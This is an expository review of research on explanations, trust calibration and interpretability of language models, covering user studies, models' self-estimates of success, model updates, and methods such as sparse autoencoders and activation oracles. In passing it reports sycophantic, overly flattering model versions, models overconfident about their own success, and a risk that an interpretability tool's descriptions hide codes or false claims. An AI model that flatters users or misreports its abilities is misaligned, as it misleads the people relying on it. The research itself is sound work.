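The kind of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the AI's verdict. All three groups used correct verdicts about twice as often as incorrect ones, probably because they read the documents. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

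In earlier experiments with links to outside sources, people clicked the links only 10% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen, one click away, which should matter if the cost-benefit account is right, because it reduces effort. Explanations may have reduced effort too. People who got no explanation opened every document 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups, but they did not make noticeably better use of the AI's verdicts.

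The experiment had no group without documents, so it cannot show how much the documents helped. Choosing to do more research is also easier than deciding that the AI is wrong, and people may have chosen it whenever they had doubts. The documents did not name their sources, and participants looked for other signs of quality. Some gave more credit to documents with statistics, a habit that a misleading source could easily exploit.

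### Warnings about a model's limits

The experiments described so far counted people's decisions. Others ask people how much they trust a system, which is easier to measure but harder to interpret. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included scores for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma and how reliable the prediction was, along with a saliency map. Each participant first received one of five introductions. The shortest gave no example predictions. The fullest gave a confident prediction and an unconfident one as examples, and warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's prediction.

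People who received the warning reported more trust in the individual predictions than people who received the shortest introduction, with averages of about 0.73 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. They may have taken the frankness as a sign of competence, or they may have trusted the system more because they knew more about it. The warning also came with two examples, so this comparison does not isolate its effect. The groups that saw examples without the warning did not differ significantly in trust from the group that received it.

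To judge whether the extra trust was justified, Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, including its accuracy on the cases each person saw. The gap between trust and performance differed significantly between the two introductions on three of the six measures. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained an average of 31% of the variation in this gap, compared with about 3% for the introduction. They found no evidence that people's trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases, but participants were not told the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

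People in this experiment rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was, but they never had to accept or reject one. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. A questionnaire about trust may therefore be measuring a general impression of quality, which need not determine what someone would do about a mole on their own arm.

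### A display of a chatbot's internal traits

The explanations in these experiments described or defended a single answer. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) of the MIT Media Lab tried to show people something about a model's general behaviour, using measurements from inside it. They studied people who design their own chatbots by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before any conversation. An instruction to be supportive, for example, may produce a chatbot that agrees with everything its user says.

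Their display covers eight pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic, or sycophantic and honest. It uses the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. The researchers worked out a score for each pair as follows:

1. A language model wrote five pairs of opposite system prompts, such as one that asks for compassion and one that asks for detachment, and 40 situations to respond to, such as a friend losing a job.
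2. The chatbot's model, a small one called Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, responded to every situation under every prompt, which made 400 responses. The researchers recorded its activations.
3. Another language model rated how strongly each response showed the trait, and the researchers discarded responses that did not fit their prompt.
4. They averaged the activations for each side and subtracted one average from the other. The result, called a persona vector, is a direction in the model's activations that runs from one trait to its opposite.
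5. When a user writes a new system prompt, the program takes the activations at the end of the prompt and calculates how far they lie along that direction.

If **a** is the list of activations for the user's prompt and **b** is the persona vector, the score is

s = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖

where **a** · **b** means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and ‖**b**‖ is the length of **b**. Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (5, 6) for empathetic responses and (2, 2) for unempathetic ones. The persona vector would be (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A prompt with activations (2, 1) would score (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. The program then divides by the highest score that deliberately extreme prompts achieved. If that was 4, the display would show the chatbot as 50% empathetic.

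The researchers tested the scores on prompts written to express each trait at five levels. The level explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The display was therefore least reliable for two of the three traits that the researchers included for safety reasons.

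Eighty people then designed a chatbot for emotional support and talked to it for up to ten minutes. Before the conversation, everyone predicted their chatbot's traits, and about half then saw the display. The predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. People overestimated how empathetic, encouraging and honest their chatbots would be, and underestimated how sycophantic they would be.

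Karny and colleagues compared people's predictions with the scores, not with what the chatbots said, so the disagreement does not quite show that people misjudged their chatbots' behaviour. Some of it may come from the scale. A score of 50% means half as much of a trait as the most extreme prompts, and someone who rated their chatbot's empathy at 8 out of 10 was probably using a different standard. People's predictions did correlate with the scores on all 15 traits, so they had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait.

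The display changed people's behaviour very little. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their prompt, compared with 1.58 for the others, and the finished chatbots had similar traits. The two groups were equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. But people rated the display's helpfulness at 6 out of 7, and those who saw it reported more trust in their chatbot afterwards (5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13, p = 0.042).

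Even the effect on trust is doubtful, because the group with the display had reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. There was also no sign that the chatbots had become more trustworthy to justify any increase in trust.

The researchers suggest that the task was too easy, since most reasonable prompts produce an acceptable supportive chatbot, and that ten minutes was too short. Both explanations seem plausible. One participant had asked for honesty, saw on the display that the chatbot did not prioritize honesty, and then received false information from the chatbot. The display had warned this participant as intended, but the warning is useful only to someone who knows how to change the prompt in response.

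### What people say and what they do

Reported trust and reliance are loosely related. In the fact-checking experiment, people who reported more trust in the AI also used its verdicts more often, and trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. They also tended to use the explanations more and the documents less. The link between trust and use of the verdicts is uncertain, though, because Warren and colleagues report a positive correlation of 0.43 across all participants but a negative one within each of the three groups. That is almost impossible when the groups have such similar averages, so one set of figures probably contains a mistake.

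People may also dislike the things that help them. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can rely on an AI, for example by delaying its explanation. With cognitive forcing, participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that asks customers which explanation they prefer might well choose one that helps them less.

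### The case against calibrating trust with explanations

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), argues that the whole approach is mistaken because post hoc explanations of complex models cannot achieve their supporters' goal of calibrating ordinary users' trust. It cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations reduced their diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognize the bias.

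Afroogh and colleagues mainly argue that faithful explanations of a neural network are too complicated for most users, while simple ones misrepresent it and give people a false sense of understanding. This dilemma recalls Dietterich's worry about complexity. They would rather have experts test an AI's outputs and certify the system, much as doctors safely prescribed acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades based on clinical trials, without fully knowing how it works.

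The dilemma is a real problem for explanations that are supposed to show how a model works, but other explanations may improve reliance because people can sometimes check an answer without knowing how the model reached it. Someone who follows a suggested route through a maze learns whether it leads to the exit, a trivia player can compare an explanation with a clue, and a reader can open the document behind a verdict. The two-sided arguments about exam answers came from a different model, so they were not faithful accounts of DeepSeek R1's reasoning, but they may still have helped.

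The maze experiments are the strongest evidence for explanations of this kind, because the researchers varied how much effort checking took and overreliance changed as they predicted. The evidence for source documents and two-sided arguments is weaker, and two-sided highlights did not improve accuracy on the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' much larger experiment. The user's own knowledge also matters. In the exam study, people who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the AI correctly 80% of the time without an explanation, though this figure is based on only a few responses.

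Certification would help most where users cannot check a model's predictions themselves. Someone using a skin-lesion app cannot verify its prediction from a heatmap, and good evidence on how often the app is right would be more useful to them. But to know when to doubt the app, they would need separate accuracy figures for different kinds of lesion, skin and photograph, and a way to tell which figures applied to their case.

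## What people infer about a model from using it

Few users have accuracy figures for cases like their own, so they learn what a model can do mostly by using it. They ask it questions, notice which answers seem right, and guess how it will do on the next task. Users form this impression whether or not anyone explains the model to them, so a transparency method is worth having only if it improves on that impression.

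### From one answer to the next

People often judge one another from small samples, and they do it fairly well. A teacher who sees a student solve a hard calculus problem expects the student to manage fractions. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe this reasoning with a simple model in which each person has a level of ability, each task a level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty.

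Here is an example with invented figures. A strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 70% and 10%. A teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak should revise that estimate after a single problem:

| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 86% |
| Solves an easy problem | 58% |
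| Fails a hard problem | 31% |
| Fails an easy problem | 14% |

People learn the most about another person's ability from seeing them fail an easy problem or solve a hard one. The same reasoning misleads people about a program when what is hard for the program differs from what is hard for people.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how a more capable model can give its users more wrong answers. Suppose one program can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. Someone who sees the second program solve multivariable problems will probably trust it with all three subjects. If they ask equally many questions on each, a third of the answers will be wrong. People who use the first program only for arithmetic will get no wrong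 answers.

To measure how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 standard test tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles, and the survey collected 18,972 pairs of estimates. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the researchers used a program to find pairs that would. Seeing a wrong answer tended to change estimates more than seeing a right one.

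They then compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models. If *b* is the estimated chance that an answer is right, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for each answer is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where α sets how much a misplaced expectation of success matters. The researchers divided the average by its maximum, so that perfect expectations score 1. With α = 1, which suits someone who will use a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score, at 0.569. With α = 99, which suits someone who wants to be 99% sure, GPT-4 had the worst, at 0.379. The best score at that setting, 0.392, belonged to Alpaca, a small and much weaker model.

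A likely reason is that a more capable model gives people more successes to generalise from, which also raises their expectations on questions it will get wrong. But the scores at the strict setting are close together, and they imply that for every model, people would have put the chance of a correct answer at a little over 60% on questions the model got wrong. The expectations in this comparison also came from a program fitted to the survey, not directly from people. The result is therefore better evidence that people fail to anticipate errors in general than that larger models are more misleading.

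### What later studies found

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, but their abilities are still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) notes that models which have contributed to major mathematical proofs can still fail at tasks people consider routine.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people apply human standards of difficulty to AI. They used 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) solved 82% of them, and the average person solved 67%. ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how many people found a problem hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that were hard for people, though difficulty affected these predictions about half as much as it affected their predictions of another person's success. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

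In a second experiment, the researchers showed about 900 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were all equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make. A chatbot asked which car seat to buy, for example, might explain where to install one, which is a reasonable mistake, or recommend baby food, which is a stranger one. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so a few strange mistakes put people off a tool that might have helped them.

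People also seem to expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that they kept this expectation even after seeing evidence against it. Researchers can make the same mistake when they use language models to simulate people in experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that a model that matches human answers in one study may not match them in a related one.

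### Judging a single answer

If a model's wrong answers look doubtful, a user may not need to know how good the model is in general. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether readers can tell which answers are likely to be wrong. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, with explanations the models had written, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these ratings with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, information users don't normally see.

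The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each kind of rating separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' own confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers' ratings had an AUC of only 0.59 or 0.60, so readers were much closer to Paul than to Ines in the first section's example.

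Readers also overestimated the accuracy of the two models that answered multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. The models answered only about half of them correctly.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers also trusted an answer much less if it began "I am not sure" than if it began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, and readers were better at telling which of these were right. Their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge, so they could doubt an answer without knowing a better one.

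### Why one success predicts so little

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, examined how far a model's success on one task carries over to similar tasks. They asked language models to predict one column from the others in 31 datasets on subjects such as health, finance and transport, without any training on the data. Using different columns as the target gave 316 tasks. For example, a model might use a health survey to predict who has diabetes, and then predict another answer in the same survey.

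Success varied widely, even within a dataset. Many datasets included some tasks with an AUC above 0.9 and others below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. For GPT-4o mini, only 19% of the variation in AUC was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks on the same dataset. A practitioner who checked the model on several columns would have learned little about how it would do on the next one.

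Some of this variation has nothing to do with language models, because some things are hard for any model to predict, such as whether a person in a health survey was born on a Tuesday. To adjust for this, the researchers divided each score by that of a conventional model trained on the data. Differences between datasets then accounted for 53% of the variation. This suggests that GPT-4o mini was better at some subjects than others, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that it found no evidence of models being reliably good within some domains. But the 19% matters more to users, who mostly want to know whether the predictions will be right.

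The spread of a model's predictions was a better guide to how well it would do on a task than the task's subject. On some tasks, the models gave nearly the same prediction for everyone, which is a sign that they had little to go on. Tasks on which GPT-4o mini's predictions were widely spread had an average AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for all tasks. Anyone can check the spread without knowing the right answers or seeing inside the model, but Ren and colleagues recommend it only for screening, because the models still predicted poorly on some tasks with widely spread predictions.

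A model may fail a task because of the prompt's format or length and succeed when someone asks differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, compares this to a child failing a test because the wording is confusing. A single failure or success therefore does not establish whether a model has an ability.

### When experts can tell

Experts did much better in *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test of 405 questions about the results of physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. The 15 models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and experts answering questions in their own subfields were right about 20% of the time. The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment.

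Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible to predict and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were also more accurate on questions the experts rated feasible or easy. The experts' accuracy averaged 20% across all questions, so only a minority of questions can have received the top rating. Answering a quarter of the questions with 80% accuracy would produce that average even if every other answer were wrong.

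This seems to contradict the results for school mathematics, where how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it, probably because the tasks differ. A mathematics problem has a definite answer that follows from the question, and people and programs may fail at different steps. The result of an experiment may depend on facts that no one has yet discovered, which makes it hard for anyone to predict. The experts could judge the questions without knowing anything about the models. Similarly, much of the variation in the study by Ren and colleagues came from how predictable each column was. Someone who knows a subject well may therefore be able to identify questions that no model can answer, but this will not help them anticipate the strange failures on easy ones.

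### Asking the model about its limits

A model could help its users by telling them what it cannot do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most still gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could do than for tasks they could not. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing the two, though Claude models improved from one version to the next.

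The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts. A model could decline a contract or attempt the task, earning $1 for success and losing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. If a model estimates its chance of success at 70%, accepting appears to be worth 40 cents on average, but if its real chance is 50%, the average gain is zero. The models mostly chose sensibly given their estimates, but they earned less than they could have because the estimates were too high.

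Some models, including several versions of Claude Sonnet, became more cautious after failures and earned more, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They hardly improved at picking the tasks they could do. GPT-4.1 barely changed. A user who points out a model's mistakes may therefore make it more hesitant without making it much better at judging which tasks it can do.

In a final experiment, models worked on longer programming tasks of up to 70 steps and estimated their chance of eventual success after each step. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as the work progressed. At first, these models' confidence rose faster on tasks they would complete than on tasks they would fail, which made their estimates more informative. Later, their confidence on the tasks they would fail caught up, and the estimates became less informative than they had been at the start. Most OpenAI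 models became better at distinguishing success from failure as they worked. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have since had several successors, which may be better calibrated. *SciPredict* included slightly newer ones, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and their ratings of their own confidence bore little relation to their accuracy. In the work by Ren and colleagues, asking a model to rate its skill at a task was less reliable than looking at the spread of its predictions. (A later section describes attempts to train models to predict how their own answers would change.)

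Even honest, well-calibrated confidence may not separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives users no way to pick out the errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives a more realistic example, in which a model cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, but loses more than half of its right answers in the process.

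### When the model changes

What people learn about a model may stop being true when its developer updates it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 on the same prompts. Results stayed stable or improved in most cases but got worse in 22.9% of them. Large declines were almost twice as common for things the prompt had not explicitly asked for. For instance, GPT-4o's answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim between the May and August 2024 versions. Users tend not to ask for what a model already does, so an update can easily remove something they had come to expect.

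Users may not know when a model has been updated or replaced by another, so they may attribute the behavior of several models to one. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original. During that time OpenAI updated it repeatedly, and in April 2025 withdrew one update because it made the model too flattering. Later that year, ChatGPT began switching some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had selected.

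When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users objected and the company temporarily restored the old model. It later acknowledged that some people had needed more time to move their work. Wu collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, but the posts mostly show why people valued the model, not whether they could predict how its successor would behave.

There is little direct evidence on that question. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) comes closest, using records of about 140,000 chatbot sessions by 7,955 users. People settled into habitual ways of wording their requests within three to five sessions. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording became more varied again, as if they were exploring a new system. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people do not simply carry on as before. However,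 these users chose to switch, perhaps because they had new kinds of work to do. The wording of requests is also only indirect evidence of what people expect.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how the combined performance of people and a model can drop substantially after an update if people still expect the old behavior. Performance then gradually recovers as they correct their mental models, though this may take longer if no one tells them what has changed. Some users may also defer to the new version just because it is newer.

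### Practice with feedback

Under good conditions, people quickly learn to judge whether an AI's answers are right. In an experiment that took about nine minutes, Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 rounds in which they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out. The AI was simulated and right half the time. With an overconfident AI, people's judgements went from 55% correct in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten.

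Real models are harder to learn about than the AI in this experiment, where someone who used the confidence figures perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, far more often than any real model's confidence would allow. People also found it hard to abandon a strong expectation. In one version, higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, and 44% of participants never properly learned this.

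The belief that the same problems are hard for AI as for people also seems difficult to change. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people assign 60 mathematics problems to either a human or an AI, and told them after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers, much like many popular chatbots, only 55% of people ended up with this policy, and 34% gave everything to the AI. When the researchers presented the AI as a plain "black box", 73% found the best policy.

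People may learn almost nothing about a model's reliability from using it if they don't find out whether its answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of five reasoning questions with a language model. Some people talked to a model that always argued for the right answer, and others to one that always argued for the wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

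The questions were hard enough that people working alone did no better than chance, so they were unlikely to notice the model's mistakes. Many real users are in the same position. A programmer can often run a model's code and see within minutes whether it works, but someone who asks about a symptom or a contract may not learn for months whether the answer was right, and by then they may be using a different model.

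## Reading a neural network's internals and asking it to explain itself

People who rarely find out whether a model's answers were right need another way to judge it. They can read the model's activations (its internal numbers) or ask it to explain itself. Researchers have developed several methods of each kind for large language models. All of these methods produce output that a person can read, but that output can be wrong about the model.

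### Concepts as directions

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. The list is a vector, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a common working assumption that networks represent many concepts as directions in this space. For example, the further an activation vector extends in the direction for "sarcasm", the more strongly the model represents sarcasm at that token. The persona vectors behind the chatbot display in an earlier section were directions of this kind, but that method works only if the user already has a trait in mind.

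Other concepts can be hard to find in individual neurons, each of which supplies one number in a list of activations, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work because only a few concepts are present at a time.

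If networks mix concepts because they have too few neurons, larger ones might be easier to read. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using nine image-recognition networks, the largest with 13 times as many weights as the smallest. More than 1,900 people saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit (a neuron or a group of similar ones) and nine that did not. They then predicted which of two new pictures would activate it more.

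When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the newer networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. People's scores fell sharply when the two new pictures were less extreme. The study covered single units in vision models and did not test whether other directions are easier to understand.

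### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that researchers train on another model's activations to search for such directions without starting from a list of concepts. They call the directions it finds "features", though these are not inputs like age or temperature.

The encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a list **z** that gives the strength of each feature:

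**z** = ReLU(W₁**x** + **b**₁)

W₁ and **b**₁ are weights that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list **z** is usually many times longer than **x**, but most of its entries should be zero.

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength:

**x̂** = W₂**z** + **b**₂

The columns of W₂ are the feature directions, each with a length of 1. Training minimizes the average of this loss over a very large number of activation vectors:

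L = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that encourages sparsity, meaning few active features. The researcher chooses the penalty's weight, λ. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly.

Suppose a model has two activations, and an autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let **x** = (3, 4) and let **b**₂ be zero. If the encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, it gets 3, 4 and 5. Adding a **b**₁ of (−4, −4, 0) gives −1, 0 and 5, and ReLU turns these into **z** = (0, 0, 5). The decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches **x** exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Feature strengths of (3, 4, 0) would also reconstruct **x** exactly, but the loss would be 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, so training favours the description with one active feature.

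The features come without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model suggests what those passages have in common. Researchers can test the label by having a language model use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

Automated labelling is necessary because there are so many features. Dario Amodei reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic, the company he runs, found more than 30 million in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affected its output.

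### What autoencoders miss

Suppose the activations in the example were (3.8, 3.4) instead. The encoder would still give (0, 0, 5), and the reconstruction would still be (3, 4), so anyone reading the features could not tell the two activation vectors apart. The part missing from the reconstruction is only about 4% of the new vector's squared length, but the model might use it to decide whether to refuse a request.

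The part of a large model's activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct matters a good deal. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training computation.

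A label can also fit the passages someone inspected but not others. Suppose the 20 passages that activate a feature most strongly all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and the feature is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge". It may also respond more weakly to fog, or to any red bridge, and a practitioner who relied on the label would misread those cases. Bricken and colleagues therefore ask that a label make sense across varied data, and that the feature's effect on the model's output match the label.

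In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual measures of success show that an autoencoder has found the right features. They made artificial activations by adding up known directions, about 20 at a time from a set of 3,200. In the more realistic version, some directions appeared far more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance in the activations (0% is no better than always guessing the average). Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

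This test was probably harder than the real task, because it packed 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions, where they overlap much more than they would in thousands. For their second test, Korznikov and colleagues used activations from real language models. In the spirit of the random-weights check for saliency maps, they built autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values, or held close to them, and trained the rest:

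| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score for labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Single features identify known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing features edits the model's output as intended | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that good scores on these measures are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses. Trained features could still be meaningful, since one kind of partly random autoencoder could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees and so had some room to learn.

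### Activation oracles

Checking thousands of labelled features for each token is slow, and an activation oracle lets people ask a question instead. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study:

1. They ran the original model on a text and saved the activations for one or more tokens.
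2. They wrote a question, such as whether the text was positive, with a placeholder for each saved vector.
3. They added the saved vectors to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders, after scaling them to the same length.
4. They trained the oracle to give the right answer.

Some questions were about the instructions a chatbot had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In a third task, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the saved ones. The researchers could generate about a million examples because they took the answers from the texts. They did not know whether the activations contained those answers. When the activations did not, training would have rewarded the oracle for guessing.

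Oracles can find some information that is not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave the oracles activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles often answered even when they had little information, because no one had trained them to express uncertainty.

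Even a correct answer may reveal little about the model's internal state. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, explain that an oracle may work out the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as a chatbot could by reading the text. To discourage this, they had a language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and write new training questions about the second part. The questions had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but possible to answer from its activations. With this and other changes, oracles became less vague and made up fewer details, though they still did so often.

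Bauer and colleagues also found a simple way to tell which answers to trust. They asked an oracle the same question ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight responses agreed. On a task where the oracle had to name a secret word, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3% among the answers kept, but only 19.4% of cases produced one. Like Ines in the first section, a practitioner who uses this method gets fewer answers but has a better idea of which to accept. The method may work less well on other questions, since an oracle can repeat the same mistake ten times.

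### Natural-language autoencoders

The wording of a question can influence an oracle's answer. If someone asks whether a model believes its user is Russian, the oracle may answer yes because the idea is plausible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no question. It works like a sparse autoencoder, but uses a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of feature strengths. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation vector in words. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone.

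Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and guesses what a model would be attending to at the end of each one. The researchers train the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the model's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. In the second stage, they reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error, ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖², where **h** is the original vector and **ĥ** the rebuilt one, and train the reconstructor to reduce the same error. By the end of training, the rebuilt vectors explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals.

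Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions reflected anything the model used. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme about someone who grabs a carrot. The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, and the second line ended with that word. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activations, the second line usually stopped ending in "rabbit", and about half the time the model completed a rhyme with "mouse" or "house". Opus 4.6 had apparently planned its rhyme in advance, and the description reflected that plan.

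The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. According to *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about the theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring across several tokens were more likely to be true, so they read the descriptions mainly for repeated themes.

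Training does not penalize false statements as long as the reconstructor can use them. Suppose the verbalizer always mentions Portuguese fishing villages when a text is about Latin American textiles. The reconstructor can learn that the villages indicate textiles and rebuild the activations accurately, but a human reader will be misled. The researchers checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which hardly affected the reconstructions. This makes a code based on particular words unlikely, but the tests would not detect the false mention of fishing villages, because it would keep its meaning when paraphrased or translated.

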